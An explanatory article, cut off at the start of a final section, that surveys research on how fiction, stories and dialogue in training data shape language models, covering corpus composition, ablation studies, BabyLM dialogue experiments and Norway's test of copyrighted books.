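# What fiction, stories and dialogue in training data contribute to a language model's values and reasoning

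## What is narrative training data, and how can its effect be measured?

Narrative training data is the part of a language model's training text that describes characters and a sequence of events. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word comes next. Developers train it on trillions of words of existing writing, including web pages, encyclopedias, scientific papers and computer code, as well as novels, film scripts, fan fiction, memoirs and stories posted on forums. Researchers want to know whether the stories teach the model skills, such as keeping track of who is speaking to whom, and whether they shape its behavior, since they contain many examples of people and robots behaving well or badly.

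Narrative text can be true, like a memoir or a newspaper's account of a rescue. Fiction is narrative in which the characters and events are invented. Dialogue, meaning text in which speakers take turns, can be fictional or real. It appears in novels and scripts, as well as in interviews, court transcripts, comment threads and chatbot logs.

These borders are hard to turn into a rule that software can apply to billions of documents. The rule in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a study of the data that developers use late in training, covers "creative writing". It includes short stories, screenplays and fictional dialogue, but also poems and song lyrics, which need not tell a story, and literary memoirs, which are not invented. It excludes reviews and essays about novels. A count of creative writing under this rule therefore overlaps heavily with narrative and fiction but is not a count of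 either.

### How a model learns from text

Next-word prediction is older than neural networks. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace it to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on coding messages. A model of Shannon's kind counts how often "me" follows "Call" in a body of text, and how often "Ishmael" follows "me", then converts the counts into probabilities. A large language model replaces the counts with a neural network, which can handle sequences that did not appear in its training data and can use a very long stretch of preceding text.

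During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The sum has no term for whether a sentence is invented, so a line from *Moby-Dick* counts in the same way as a line from a census table. Anything a model learns about the difference between them must come from the surrounding text.

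Developers repeat this over several stages. The stages are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic text, and then a short extension on 50 or 100 billion tokens teaches the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which has no settled character. Given the opening of a ghost story, it continues the story, and given the start of an interview, it writes both the questions and the answers.

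Post-training turns this text predictor into something people can use. The Olmo 3 team first trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The result is the Assistant, the helpful character that answers when a user types a question. The Assistant is one of many personas, which are characters that a model can be led to speak and act as. A user can still ask for a pirate or a Victorian detective and get one. Stories interest people who study model behaviour largely because the base model had already been trained on dialogue from countless characters before post-training singled one of them out.

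### From BookCorpus to the web

Novels have been used to train large language models from the start. In 2018 OpenAI trained the first GPT on BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books, and Google's BERT team then used the same collection together with English Wikipedia. Roland and So call the presence of novels a historical accident. Computational linguists already had BookCorpus, and it offered full texts with the sentences in order. They also report a common but mostly unexamined belief among engineers that fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social situations.

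BookCorpus, the source of fiction for the early models, went undocumented for years until Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined its files in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT had scraped the books from Smashwords, an e-book site, to match film dialogue with sentences in novels. They took free books of more than 20,000 words and reported 11,038 of them, with almost a billion words in total. Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 distinct books. Romance made up 26.1 percent of the collection and fantasy 13.6 percent, and one folder held 600 vampire books.

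Books3 was much larger. Meta used it to train LLaMA, and Roland and So cite a study by the journalist Alex Reisner that found about 170,000 books in that model's training set, roughly a third of them fiction. The books included work by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith. Copyright lawsuits followed, and because of them Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) left Books3 out of *Dolma*, the Allen Institute's open corpus. They used public-domain books from Project Gutenberg instead, which make up 6 billion of the corpus's 3,059 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent, and not all of those books are fiction.

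The successor to Dolma has no separate book source. Ettinger and colleagues drew 76.1 percent of the pretraining mix for Olmo 3 from web pages and 13.6 percent from academic PDFs. The rest is code, mathematics and a small amount of encyclopedia text. Any fiction in the pretraining data came mostly from the open web. Midtraining added little that resembles a story. Its mix contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and 5.9 percent of it is Reddit discussions that a model had rewritten as quiz questions.

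The most useful estimate of how much fiction the web portion holds comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which labels each page by both topic and format. In its cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens, the topic "Literature" has a share of 4.9 percent and the format "Creative Writing" 1.9 percent. The format share is the better guide to fiction, although it includes poems and lyrics. The "Literature" topic includes literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, and it excludes some fiction, such as an excerpt from a novel about a first date, which goes under "Social Life".

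Narrative in the broad sense must be far more common. The largest format in the corpus is the personal blog, at 22.9 percent, which Wettig and colleagues define as typically relating personal experiences and opinions. News articles make up another 9.0 percent, and long-form nonfiction, including memoirs and obituaries, 6.6 percent. An unknown share of this text is narrative. Dialogue is also spread across formats, including comment sections at 8.3 percent and transcripts of speech at 2.5 percent. Removing every novel from a web corpus would therefore remove most of the invented characters but very little of the narrative.

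The published labels for Olmo 3 allow only a rough estimate, because the team sorted its web text by topic and not by format. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that 33 million of Olmo 3's roughly 3.89 billion pretraining documents are labelled "Literature", which is under one percent. This is consistent with the 4.9 percent above because it is a share of documents, so a haiku counts as much as a novel, and because the Olmo 3 team weighted its mix strongly towards science and software.

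To find actual stories, Hamilton and Mimno had to train their own fiction detector. On a balanced test set of 400 passages from published books, it identified 98 percent of the fiction, but only 75 percent of the passages it flagged were fiction, so it mislabelled about a third of the nonfiction. Such a detector probably overcounts fiction, especially in web text, where real fiction is rare.

They ran the same detector on Olmo 3's post-training data and found 78,958 stories. About three quarters came from WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and the collection contains a lot of fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media. The data used late in training therefore also includes stories, because users happened to ask for them.

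Other recent projects have deliberately returned to books. *Common Corpus* (2025), an open collection for pretraining, includes public-domain books and periodicals in more than a dozen languages, many of them from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. One reason it gives is that over 30 percent of user requests are creative, while web-based training sets contain little creative writing. Even BookCorpus is still in use. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) used 150 books from BookCorpus and Project Gutenberg for further training, after removing everything but the story and cutting the text into passages of 500 to 800 tokens.

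Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies behind the most widely used models, disclosed little or nothing about their training data, sometimes not even its size. Most of what outsiders know about the share of fiction in training data comes from open projects like those above.

### Three kinds of evidence

A share is not an effect, and researchers have three main ways of getting from one to the other.

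Researchers can run an ablation, in which they add or remove data and compare the resulting models. Roland and So, for example, trained one BERT model on Wikipedia alone and another on Wikipedia plus novels. Keeping the architecture and training procedure the same makes it easier to attribute differences between the models to the text. Full-size training runs cost too much to repeat for every question, so Soldaini and colleagues ran their ablations on a model of 1.2 billion parameters and stopped at 150 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues used a cheaper design for midtraining data. They trained an existing model further on 5 billion tokens of the candidate text mixed with 5 billion of web text, then compared it with one that had received 10 billion tokens of web text only. The candidate texts were meant to improve mathematics, code, question answering, instruction-following and reasoning,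 and none targeted stories.

When the total amount of training data is fixed, adding fiction means removing something else. Roland and So trained each of their models on 2 billion words. One got only Wikipedia, and the other got 500 million words of fiction and 1.5 billion of Wikipedia. Any difference between the two is the joint effect of more fiction and less Wikipedia. If an experimenter lets the total grow instead, the second model has also read more text overall. The result of any ablation depends on what the model is compared with, and it can change with the replacement text.

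A second approach starts from a finished model's output and works back to the documents behind it. Hamilton and Mimno noticed that current models keep writing about a lighthouse keeper named Elias when asked for a story, and they worked back to the source by counting words. More elaborate methods, such as influence functions, estimate how an answer would change if one training document had more or less weight.

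The lighthouse case is a warning against inferring a text's influence from its frequency. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3 percent contained at least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "Elias" and "clockmaker". "Elias" occurred about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels. Neither published fiction nor Olmo 3's pretraining text could account for this. Fewer than 4 percent of the stories in the post-training data contained any of the eleven words, though the proportion rose from 3.0 percent in the example answers to 8.0 percent in the preference pairs and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement-learning data. A few thousand stories late in training seem to have had more influence than millions of pages of literature, but word counts cannot establish cause. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted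 characters and adult material and towards the harmless stories that remain, but they did not test this.

The third approach is to write stories specifically for the experiment. A developer might generate thousands of stories in which an AI character admits its mistakes, train a model on them, and then test whether the model admits its own. Experimenters can control what these stories contain, which they can't do with BookCorpus. But the stories are artificial and often written by another model, so results obtained with them may not hold for the novels and forum stories that models are usually trained on.

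### Why genre is hard to isolate

If an ablation shows that novels improve some ability, the cause may well be something other than narrative, because novels differ from other text in many ways.

Topic is the most obvious confound. A quarter of BookCorpus is in the romance folder, so adding it adds a lot of text about couples. If a model then does better on questions about feelings, the cause may be the subject rather than the story form, and advices columns might have worked as well. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent across their web corpus (a normalized mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means no relation), so an experimenter can in principle hold the topic fixed and vary the format. The experimenter has to label the pages deliberately, though. When Wettig and colleagues had an algorithm group pages by similarity, the groups followed topic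 much more closely than format, so a researcher who relies on automatic clusters will tend to mix stories with other writing on the same subject.

A fair test of fiction would compare it with nonfiction of equal length, because long documents of any kind give a model practice in connecting a sentence with something far back in the text. Every book in BookCorpus was supposed to exceed 20,000 words, but nonfiction can be long too. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3's long-document training around academic PDFs, of which 4.5 million ran to more than 32,000 tokens. Their web filters removed very long pages, a rule that could easily exclude a whole novel posted on a single page.

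Style is harder to separate from genre, since quoted speech, "she" and "he", and short sentences are part of what makes a text read as fiction. Period also matters, because a corpus that takes its novels from the public domain adds nineteenth-century prose along with the plots, and an experiment with such books tests both at once.

Developers also filter text for what they call quality. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because these filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". The effect on fiction depends on the filter. Wettig and colleagues compared two popular ones and found that a filter that scores pages for educational value cut the share of creative writing from 1.9 to 1.3 percent, while one that favours text resembling a reference set, mostly conversations with GPT-4, raised it to 5.4 percent. Two teams could therefore start from the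 same crawl, both report that they kept only the best text, and end up with a fourfold difference in fiction that neither team chose.

Repetition compounds this. The Olmo 3 team repeated its highest-rated web text up to seven times, so a filter that rates some genres higher also makes the model train on those stories more often. In BookCorpus the repetition was unplanned. Bandy and Vincent found 2,930 books that appeared more than once, including six that appeared five times, often because the same book was in several genre folders. A young-adult romance, for example, could be in two folders and be counted twice. Any effect of "fiction" in models trained on those files is therefore partly an effect of repeating certain books.

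## What do novels and dialogue teach a model that an encyclopedia does not?

Roland and So trained two BERT models that can be compared directly, one on Wikipedia alone and one on Wikipedia plus novels. BERT predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, rather than continuing a text from left to right. For each hidden word, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary.

Novels made up a quarter of the second model's training text, close to the proportion in the original BERT. Roland and So held back a tenth of the Wikipedia articles and of the novels for testing. On 100,000 passages from the unseen articles, the Wikipedia-only model predicted the hidden word correctly 65 percent of the time and the model with novels 63 percent. On 50,000 passages from the unseen novels, the figures were 54 and 66 percent. Replacing a quarter of the encyclopedia text with fiction therefore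 lowered accuracy by two percentage points on encyclopedia text and raised it by twelve on fiction.

Accuracy measures only whether the model's first choice was right. The loss, −ln p(w | context) for a hidden word w, also reflects how much probability the model gave to the correct word, and lower is better. On the unseen novels, the average loss was 2.38 for the Wikipedia-only model and 1.66 for the model with novels. Roland and So divide the difference of about 0.71 by ln 2 (0.693) to convert it to bits, which gives a gain of 1.03 bits per word. A gain of one bit means twice the probability, so the model with novels typically gave the correct word about twice the probability that the Wikipedia-only model did. On Wikipedia, the loss was 1.72 without novels and 1.88 with them, so the model with novels did worse by about 0.23 bits per word.

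Training on novels should help a model predict novels better, just as training on tax law would help it predict tax law. The Wikipedia test is more informative because the model trained partly on novels did worse there overall but better on certain words.

### Pronouns, possibilities and speech

Roland and So compared the two models' losses for each word in the Wikipedia test set and kept the differences that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of words tested. Novels improved predictions for a couple of dozen words. Eight were pronouns ("you", "your", "he", "him", "she", "her", "herself" and "them"), and others included "know", "want", "say", "asks", "could", "would", "something", "nothing" and "eyes". Novels made predictions worse for first names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words with the largest declines.

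Roland and So interpret the pronouns as evidence that fiction teaches a model to keep track of people. A name can introduce somebody new, but "she" usually refers to someone the text has already mentioned, perhaps many words earlier. They connect the modal verbs with characters who reason aloud about what might happen, and note that "wouldn't" and "couldn't" appeared in the test articles only inside quotation marks.

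Much of this has a simpler explanation. Words such as "you" and "wants" are rare in encyclopedias and common in novels. The second model saw these words far more often in training, so it could have become better at predicting them without becoming better at following a person through a text. A test with several characters, in which the right pronoun depends on who did what, would separate the two explanations. A few words on the list, such as "scorer" and the signs for pounds and euros, have no obvious connection with character.

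Roland and So also generated fifty sentences. BERT was not designed for writing, so they hid random words in a string and let the model fill them in, repeating this hundreds of times. The Wikipedia-only model produced statements about elections, birds' nests and sports fixtures, including one about a single that "peaked at #22 on the billboard hot 100". About half of the sentences from the model trained with novels contained dialogue, such as "when i die, you will be my wife" and "wait. our man died?" Another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions.

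Novels made up a quarter of this model's training text, but about three quarters of the sentences it generated read like fiction. The three-quarters figure is rough because the sample is small and the method of generation is unusual. Still, it suggests that fiction can have a large effect on what a model writes without a specific request, even when it is a minority of the training text.

Roland and So ranked passages from the unseen books by how much the second model improved on the first, to see what the novels had contributed, and took the top passage from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot. In one, from a romance by Christina Tetreault, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue. Roland and So conclude that BERT learned from fiction how characters' intentions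 show in their behaviour. That conclusion needs a comparison with randomly chosen passages, because couples and crises are common throughout commercial romance and fantasy.

The effect probably has the same direction in current systems, because any model trained by prediction gets better at the kind of text it has more of. Its size probably differs, because BERT is tiny by present standards, only fills in missing words, and had no post-training. The comparison was also with a model trained only on an encyclopedia, whereas a current model already gets plenty of "you", "want" and "wouldn't" from blogs, comment threads and transcripts. Novels therefore have less to add, and tests with book data on larger models are a better guide to how much.

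### What happens when the story features are switched off

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied three newer base models: GPT-2, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for the internal parts that respond to stories and disabled them.

The researchers first needed a measure of how story-like a text is. They took 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, ranging from fairy tales and memoirs to legal contracts and scientific abstracts. Three other language models scored each passage from 1 to 5 on agency (how closely it stays with one or two central figures), event sequence (how clearly one thing follows another) and world (how easily a reader can picture the scene). A passage's narrativity is the average of its agency, event sequence and world scores.

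Liu and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They calculated the rank correlation between each feature's average activity in a passage and the passage's narrativity, and kept features with a correlation of at least 0.5. This left 2,529 features in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than one percent of the total in each.

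They disabled the features by subtracting their contribution from the model's activity at every layer, then tested the effect on 394 other passages that people had rated. Next-word prediction worsened more on more story-like passages, with a correlation of 0.86 in Gemma and 0.84 in Llama. When they disabled the same number of random features, the correlations were close to zero.

The models' own stories changed too. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unmodified Llama described a rider who swerves to avoid a car and hits a pothole. With only the agency features disabled, it wrote a guide that began "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience". Across 900 prompts, half asking for stories and half for explanations, disabling all the narrative features lowered the average agency score by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama. Disabling random features lowered it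 by 0.36 and 0.06. Disabling the narrative features also made repetitive or nearly empty outputs more common, but the score still fell when Liu and colleagues excluded those outputs.

They then ran standard tests on the altered models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they disabled the narrative features and, for comparison, after they disabled the same number of random features.

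| Test | Gemma: narrative features | Gemma: random features | Llama: narrative features | Llama: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English (choose the ending of a short story) | −11.6 | −2.6 | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| CosmosQA (causes and effects in personal blog stories) | −6.2 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) | −0.5 | −3.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (true answers against common misconceptions) | +3.4 | +0.6 | +2.9 | +0.5 |

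Accuracy fell most on story completion. Gemma dropped from 82.7 percent to about 71 on a test where guessing gives 50. It also got worse in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, even though Liu and colleagues had found the features using English text. In Llama, the effect was clear only in English. Accuracy fell less on questions about blog stories, and on science questions the narrative features mattered no more than random ones. The models seem to use these features to follow stories, with little sign that they rely on them to answer questions in general.

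The improvement on TruthfulQA is weak evidence for an earlier hypothesis that models make things up by filling gaps with a plausible story. The intact models scored 25.0 and 28.9 percent, only slightly above the 22.6 percent expected from guessing, and the test measured which of several fixed answers a model assigned the highest probability, not what it would write. Disabling the narrative features made no clear difference on BEGIN, which tests whether a model ranks replies that a source supports above others. On FaithDial, a similar test, Gemma did worse without those features.

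It is also unclear what all the features represent. Many of their automatically generated descriptions mention punctuation, and a Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 is described as "punctuation and sentence endings". Stories usually have shorter sentences than contracts and abstracts, so some of the selected features may respond to style. Liu and colleagues also studied finished models and did not vary the training data. They found parts of the models that matter especially for stories, but the models could have learned those parts from blogs and news as easily as from novels.

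### TinyStories and the appeal of simple text

Researchers have trained small models from scratch to find out what the training text contributes. An influential early example is *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023). At the time, models with around 125 million parameters rarely wrote more than a few coherent words. Eldan and Li suspected that the training data was too broad. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store an enormous number of facts while it learns English, and a small one might not have room for both.

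Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories that a three- or four-year-old could understand. When asked simply for children's stories, the models kept writing much the same one, so the researchers required each story to include a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words, and often a feature such as a line of dialogue or a bad ending.

Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, could write several consistent paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. Eldan and Li gave a 28-million-parameter model and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL a prompt in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. GPT2-XL continued with a quarrel about whether soup should be old or fresh. In the small model's version, the soup was bitter, and Tom apologised and found Jane some bread and cheese. In another prompt, Lily, who likes cats and dogs,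 asks her mother for a dog, and her mother says no. A 33-million-parameter model had Lily ask her father for a cat, while a 2.5-million-parameter model had her ask her mother for a dog again.

This shows that a small model can learn to tell simple stories if its training text consists of simple stories, but not that the story form was responsible. The text also had a tiny vocabulary and a narrow range of subjects, while GPT2-XL was trained on far more varied material. A small model trained on simple explanations of how to plant a seed or wash a dog might have learned to write explanations just as coherently. Simplicity for human readers may not be what matters, either. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) found that readability alone did not predict how coherent small models became or how efficiently they learned.

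### Dialogue with children against encyclopedias

Much of the later work has used real conversation instead of invented stories. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, asks researchers to train models on 10 or 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. Its first corpus was mostly transcribed speech. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that children's books made up 9 percent of it and speech addressed to children 5 percent, while ordinary and simplified Wikipedia together supplied 25 percent. Because the data mixes these sources, BabyLM results cannot isolate the effect of stories.

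In dialogue, the next sentence a model has to predict may come from someone else, who may know less or want something different. Many turns are fragments that make sense only as replies. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) kept the children's side of the conversations, arguing that removing it would leave incoherent text. It also labelled each speaker, because models did worse without the labels.

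Early results suggested that models learn grammar unusually efficiently from speech to children. In 2021 Huebner and colleagues reported that a small model trained on 5 million words of such speech matched a standard model trained on 30 billion words of other text on Zorro, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

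Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, tested this claim by training models on either speech to children or an equal amount of Wikipedia text, in English, French and German. On the Zorro grammar test, their English left-to-right model scored 76 percent when trained on speech to children and 69 percent when trained on Wikipedia. On BLiMP, a broader test of the same kind, it scored 61 percent with either training set. On subject-verb agreement, models trained on Wikipedia scored higher in all three languages, by 71 to 60 percent in English and 80 to 64 percent in French.

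The advantage on Zorro came partly from constructions involving questions, and questions make up 40 percent of the English speech to children. Padovani and colleagues also wrote new agreement tests that balanced common and rare words from each source, and models trained on Wikipedia still did better. They suggest that repetitive speech lets a model memorise common phrases, while varied text forces it to learn the rule.

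Models trained on a mix of conversation and other text did better on a grammar test than models trained on an encyclopedia. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the 2026 BabyLM corpus, using 10 and 37 million words of each. The BabyLM models scored higher in all 20 matched comparisons on the test, BLiMP. Among small models that also learned from the predictions of larger ones, the BabyLM model scored 71.8 percent and the *Britannica* model 64.7 percent with 10 million words, and 76.3 and 66.0 percent with 37 million. The BabyLM corpus includes simplified Wikipedia, so the result applies to a varied mix and not to speech alone. It is also hard to say which part of the mix helps, since the winner of the 10-million-word track in the third BabyLM Challenge used no speech to children (*A retrospective analysis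 on the use of LLMs*, 2026).

Family conversation teaches a model much less about the world than about grammar. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of home recordings from 20 English-speaking families. A GPT-2 model trained on an average family's 142,000 tokens scored 55 percent on Zorro, a grammar test, and one trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67 percent. On EWoK, where a model must pick the more plausible of two situations, scores stayed at 50 percent, the level of guessing. Models trained on TinyDialogues, a collection of conversations between children and caregivers written by GPT-4, improved more on tests of meaning and world knowledge as the data grew. TinyDialogues is also dialogue, but it covers a deliberately wide range of situations and runs to 200 million words. The low scores for real families are therefore probably due more to the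 amount and variety of the talk than to the fact that it is conversation.

### Choosing a reply and keeping track of things

Dialogue helps a model most clearly in telling whether a reply fits, which grammar tests don't measure. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, in groups of three consecutive turns. They then gave it something a caregiver had said, followed by either the child's real answer or a random answer of the same length. They left out pairs in which the child repeated the caregiver's words, so the model could not succeed by matching vocabulary.

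The dialogue model preferred the real answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a baseline trained on the full BabyLM corpus. On BLiMP it scored 56 percent, compared with the baseline's 72. The baseline came from the competition's organisers and differed in more than its training data, so these gaps are not due to dialogue alone. But the dialogue model scored lower on nearly every other test, which makes it harder to attribute its lead on replies to being a better model overall.

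Real exchanges also helped more than imitations. When Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues trained the model further to prefer children's real answers over random ones, its score rose from about 65 percent to 68 percent. When they instead used answers that a larger language model had written in a childlike style, the score stayed at about 65 percent. Real children's answers are often fragmentary and odd, and the imitations did not prepare the model for them. But the test used real answers, which gave an advantage to the model trained on them.

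Roland and So propose that novels teach a model to follow people through a text. The BabyLM results are mixed on whether conversation also helps it keep track of things. In one test, a model reads about objects being moved between boxes and must then say what is where. Models trained on Britannica beat those trained on the BabyLM corpus in 18 of Vaira and colleagues' 20 comparisons on this test. Among small models that had learned from larger ones, those trained on 10 million words scored 37 percent with Britannica and 15 percent with BabyLM. Guessing would score 20 percent. Without help from the larger models, the gap was only three points, and it reversed in a repeat run.

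Vaira and colleagues suggest that long encyclopedia articles are good practice for this task because they stay on one subject and keep referring back to it. Their data preparation may also have mattered. Britannica articles averaged about 1,090 words, while "documents" in the BabyLM corpus averaged 8.6 and were often single turns of conversation. Vaira and colleagues shuffled the documents before sampling, which probably separated many turns from the ones they answered. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues trained a model on groups of three turns, and it scored 31 percent on the same test, compared with 28 percent for its BabyLM baseline, although it was worse at grammar.

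## Does adding or removing fiction change benchmark scores?

Developers usually judge training data by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that software can mark. Most large experiments with book data treat books as a single category, so they add or remove novels together with histories, manuals and biographies. A project in Norway separated fiction from nonfiction, and its model scored slightly lower on average after extra training on fiction, but higher after extra training on nonfiction or newspapers.

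The average combines gains and losses, though, and part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers trained and tested the models. Experiments that remove all books suggest the opposite, especially on questions about everyday common sense.

### The Norwegian experiment

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights-holders told their government they were worried about their works being used to train language models, and asked for compensation. The Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library to find out how much such works improve a model. The library was well placed to do this because it has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and the rights-holders agreed to the research. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this research, called the Mímir project.

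The team trained a 7-billion-parameter base model from scratch on 40 billion words of web text, Wikipedia, code, official reports, and older books and newspapers. Almost none of this text was still controlled by publishers. The team then made nine copies of the model and trained each for 10,000 more steps, or about 42 billion tokens, on a different part of the publisher-controlled material, such as fiction, nonfiction, newspapers or translated books. Many library records gave no genre, so the team trained a classifier to tell fiction from nonfiction, with 98 percent accuracy.

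Every model was tested on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills. Each skill was scored out of 100, and the nine scores were added to give a total. Fiction lowered the total by 1.4 percent, while nonfiction raised it by 3.2 percent and newspapers by 6.4 percent.

| Skill | Base model | With fiction | With nonfiction | With newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
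| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
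| Total | 414.0 | 408.2 | 427.4 | 440.4 |

Fiction raised four of the nine scores and lowered five. In total, it scored 19.2 points lower than nonfiction. That gap comes entirely from two skills, Norwegian language, where nonfiction led by 11.3 points, and fairness and truthfulness, where it led by 8.5. On the other seven skills combined, fiction scored 0.6 points higher.

The Norwegian-language tests cover comma placement, the correction of grammatical errors, and idioms. Newspapers and nonfiction may be better training for comma placement than novels, because novelists often punctuate for effect. Without its scores on the Norwegian-language and translation tests, the model trained on newspapers would have lost its overall lead and finished below the base model.

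Both scores also rose sharply when de la Rosa and colleagues trained the base model on nearly 5,000 written instructions with example answers. The Norwegian-language score went from 38.3 to 53.5 and the translation score from 41.6 to 58.8. The total reached 445.4, higher than any of the nine copies. These few thousand examples raised the total more than 42 billion tokens of newspapers did. Some of the difference between genres may therefore reflect how readily a model answers in the expected form, rather than what it knows.

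### Was fiction at a disadvantage?

No copy in the experiment received 10,000 further steps on the original mixture, so nobody can tell how much of each change came from the new text and how much from training on a narrower range of text. All nine copies did worse than the base model on reading comprehension and summarisation, and eight did worse on translation. Reading comprehension scores fell more after training on nonfiction than after training on fiction. The declines after training on fiction therefore look like part of a general effect of specialising.

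Fiction was also the smallest collection, with 5.3 billion words, compared with 12.4 billion of nonfiction and 9.0 billion of newspapers. Every copy of the model trained for the same number of steps, so training must have repeated the fiction about 2.3 times as often as the nonfiction.

The number of passes depends on how many tokens make up a Norwegian word. By the team's rough figures, the 268 billion tokens in the first stage of training amounted to about three passes through one dataset of 40 billion words, or two through another of 82 billion. That implies 1.6 to 2.2 tokens per word. At those rates, 42 billion tokens equal 3.6 to 4.9 passes through the fiction, 1.5 to 2.1 through the nonfiction, and 2.1 to 2.9 through the newspapers.

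Repeating data a few times does not necessarily do harm, but the results for the other subsets don't rule out that it did here. Translated books, the smallest subset at 4.7 billion words, also lowered the total, to 409.5, although the paper's text names fiction as the only subset to do so. Books originally written in Norwegian, at 13.4 billion words, raised the total to 427.9. Fiction and translated books were therefore the two most repeated subsets and the only two that lowered the total. They may also overlap in content, because many translated books are probably novels. A fairer test would cut the nonfiction to 5.3 billion words, repeat it as often as the fiction, and check whether it kept its advantage.

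Fiction seems to lower scores less when it is mixed with other text. The copy trained on all books, with fiction supplying about 30 percent of the words, scored 427.3, and the copy trained on nonfiction alone scored 427.4. When newspapers were added, the scores were 435.6 with all books and 441.0 with only nonfiction. The team trained each copy only once, so chance could account for a gap of a few points.

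Another comparison from the project suggests that the choice of books matters less when a model has already been trained on a lot of text. Training from scratch on a larger dataset, which included all the protected books and newspapers plus more web text, gave a total score 6.7 percent higher than training on the base dataset. When the team repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, the advantage shrank to 0.6 percent. Current models train on far more text than either of these, so the Norwegian percentages are a poor guide to what a novel would add to their scores.

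### What the Norwegian tests could not detect

Almost nothing in the test suite resembles reading or writing a story. The tasks include judging professional reviews, answering quiz questions, summarising news articles and translating sentences. None requires a model to follow a plot, explain a character's motive or continue a scene. A suite like this would have missed most of the damage from disabling a model's narrative features, described in the previous section, because the damage was mainly to story completion.

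The variation score comes closest to measuring writing. Fiction scored 7.8 percent above the base model and at least two points ahead of every other subset. The score reflects how little a model repeats itself, but it also includes a readability measure based on sentence length and the share of long words. Novels tend to use short sentences and common words, so some of the improvement may reflect simpler style rather than more variety.

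Commonsense reasoning also improved, by 1.5 points with fiction and 0.8 with nonfiction. Translated books raised it by 3.5 points, the largest gain of any subset, although their total score was poor. The test, a Norwegian adaptation of CommonsenseQA, has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

De la Rosa and colleagues call for new benchmarks covering creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language. They also want to compare types of fiction, since a historical novel and a fantasy series may teach a model different things. Until someone runs such tests, the 1.4 percent drop is mainly evidence that adding many novels to the training data does not improve comma placement, summaries or translations.

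### What models lose without books

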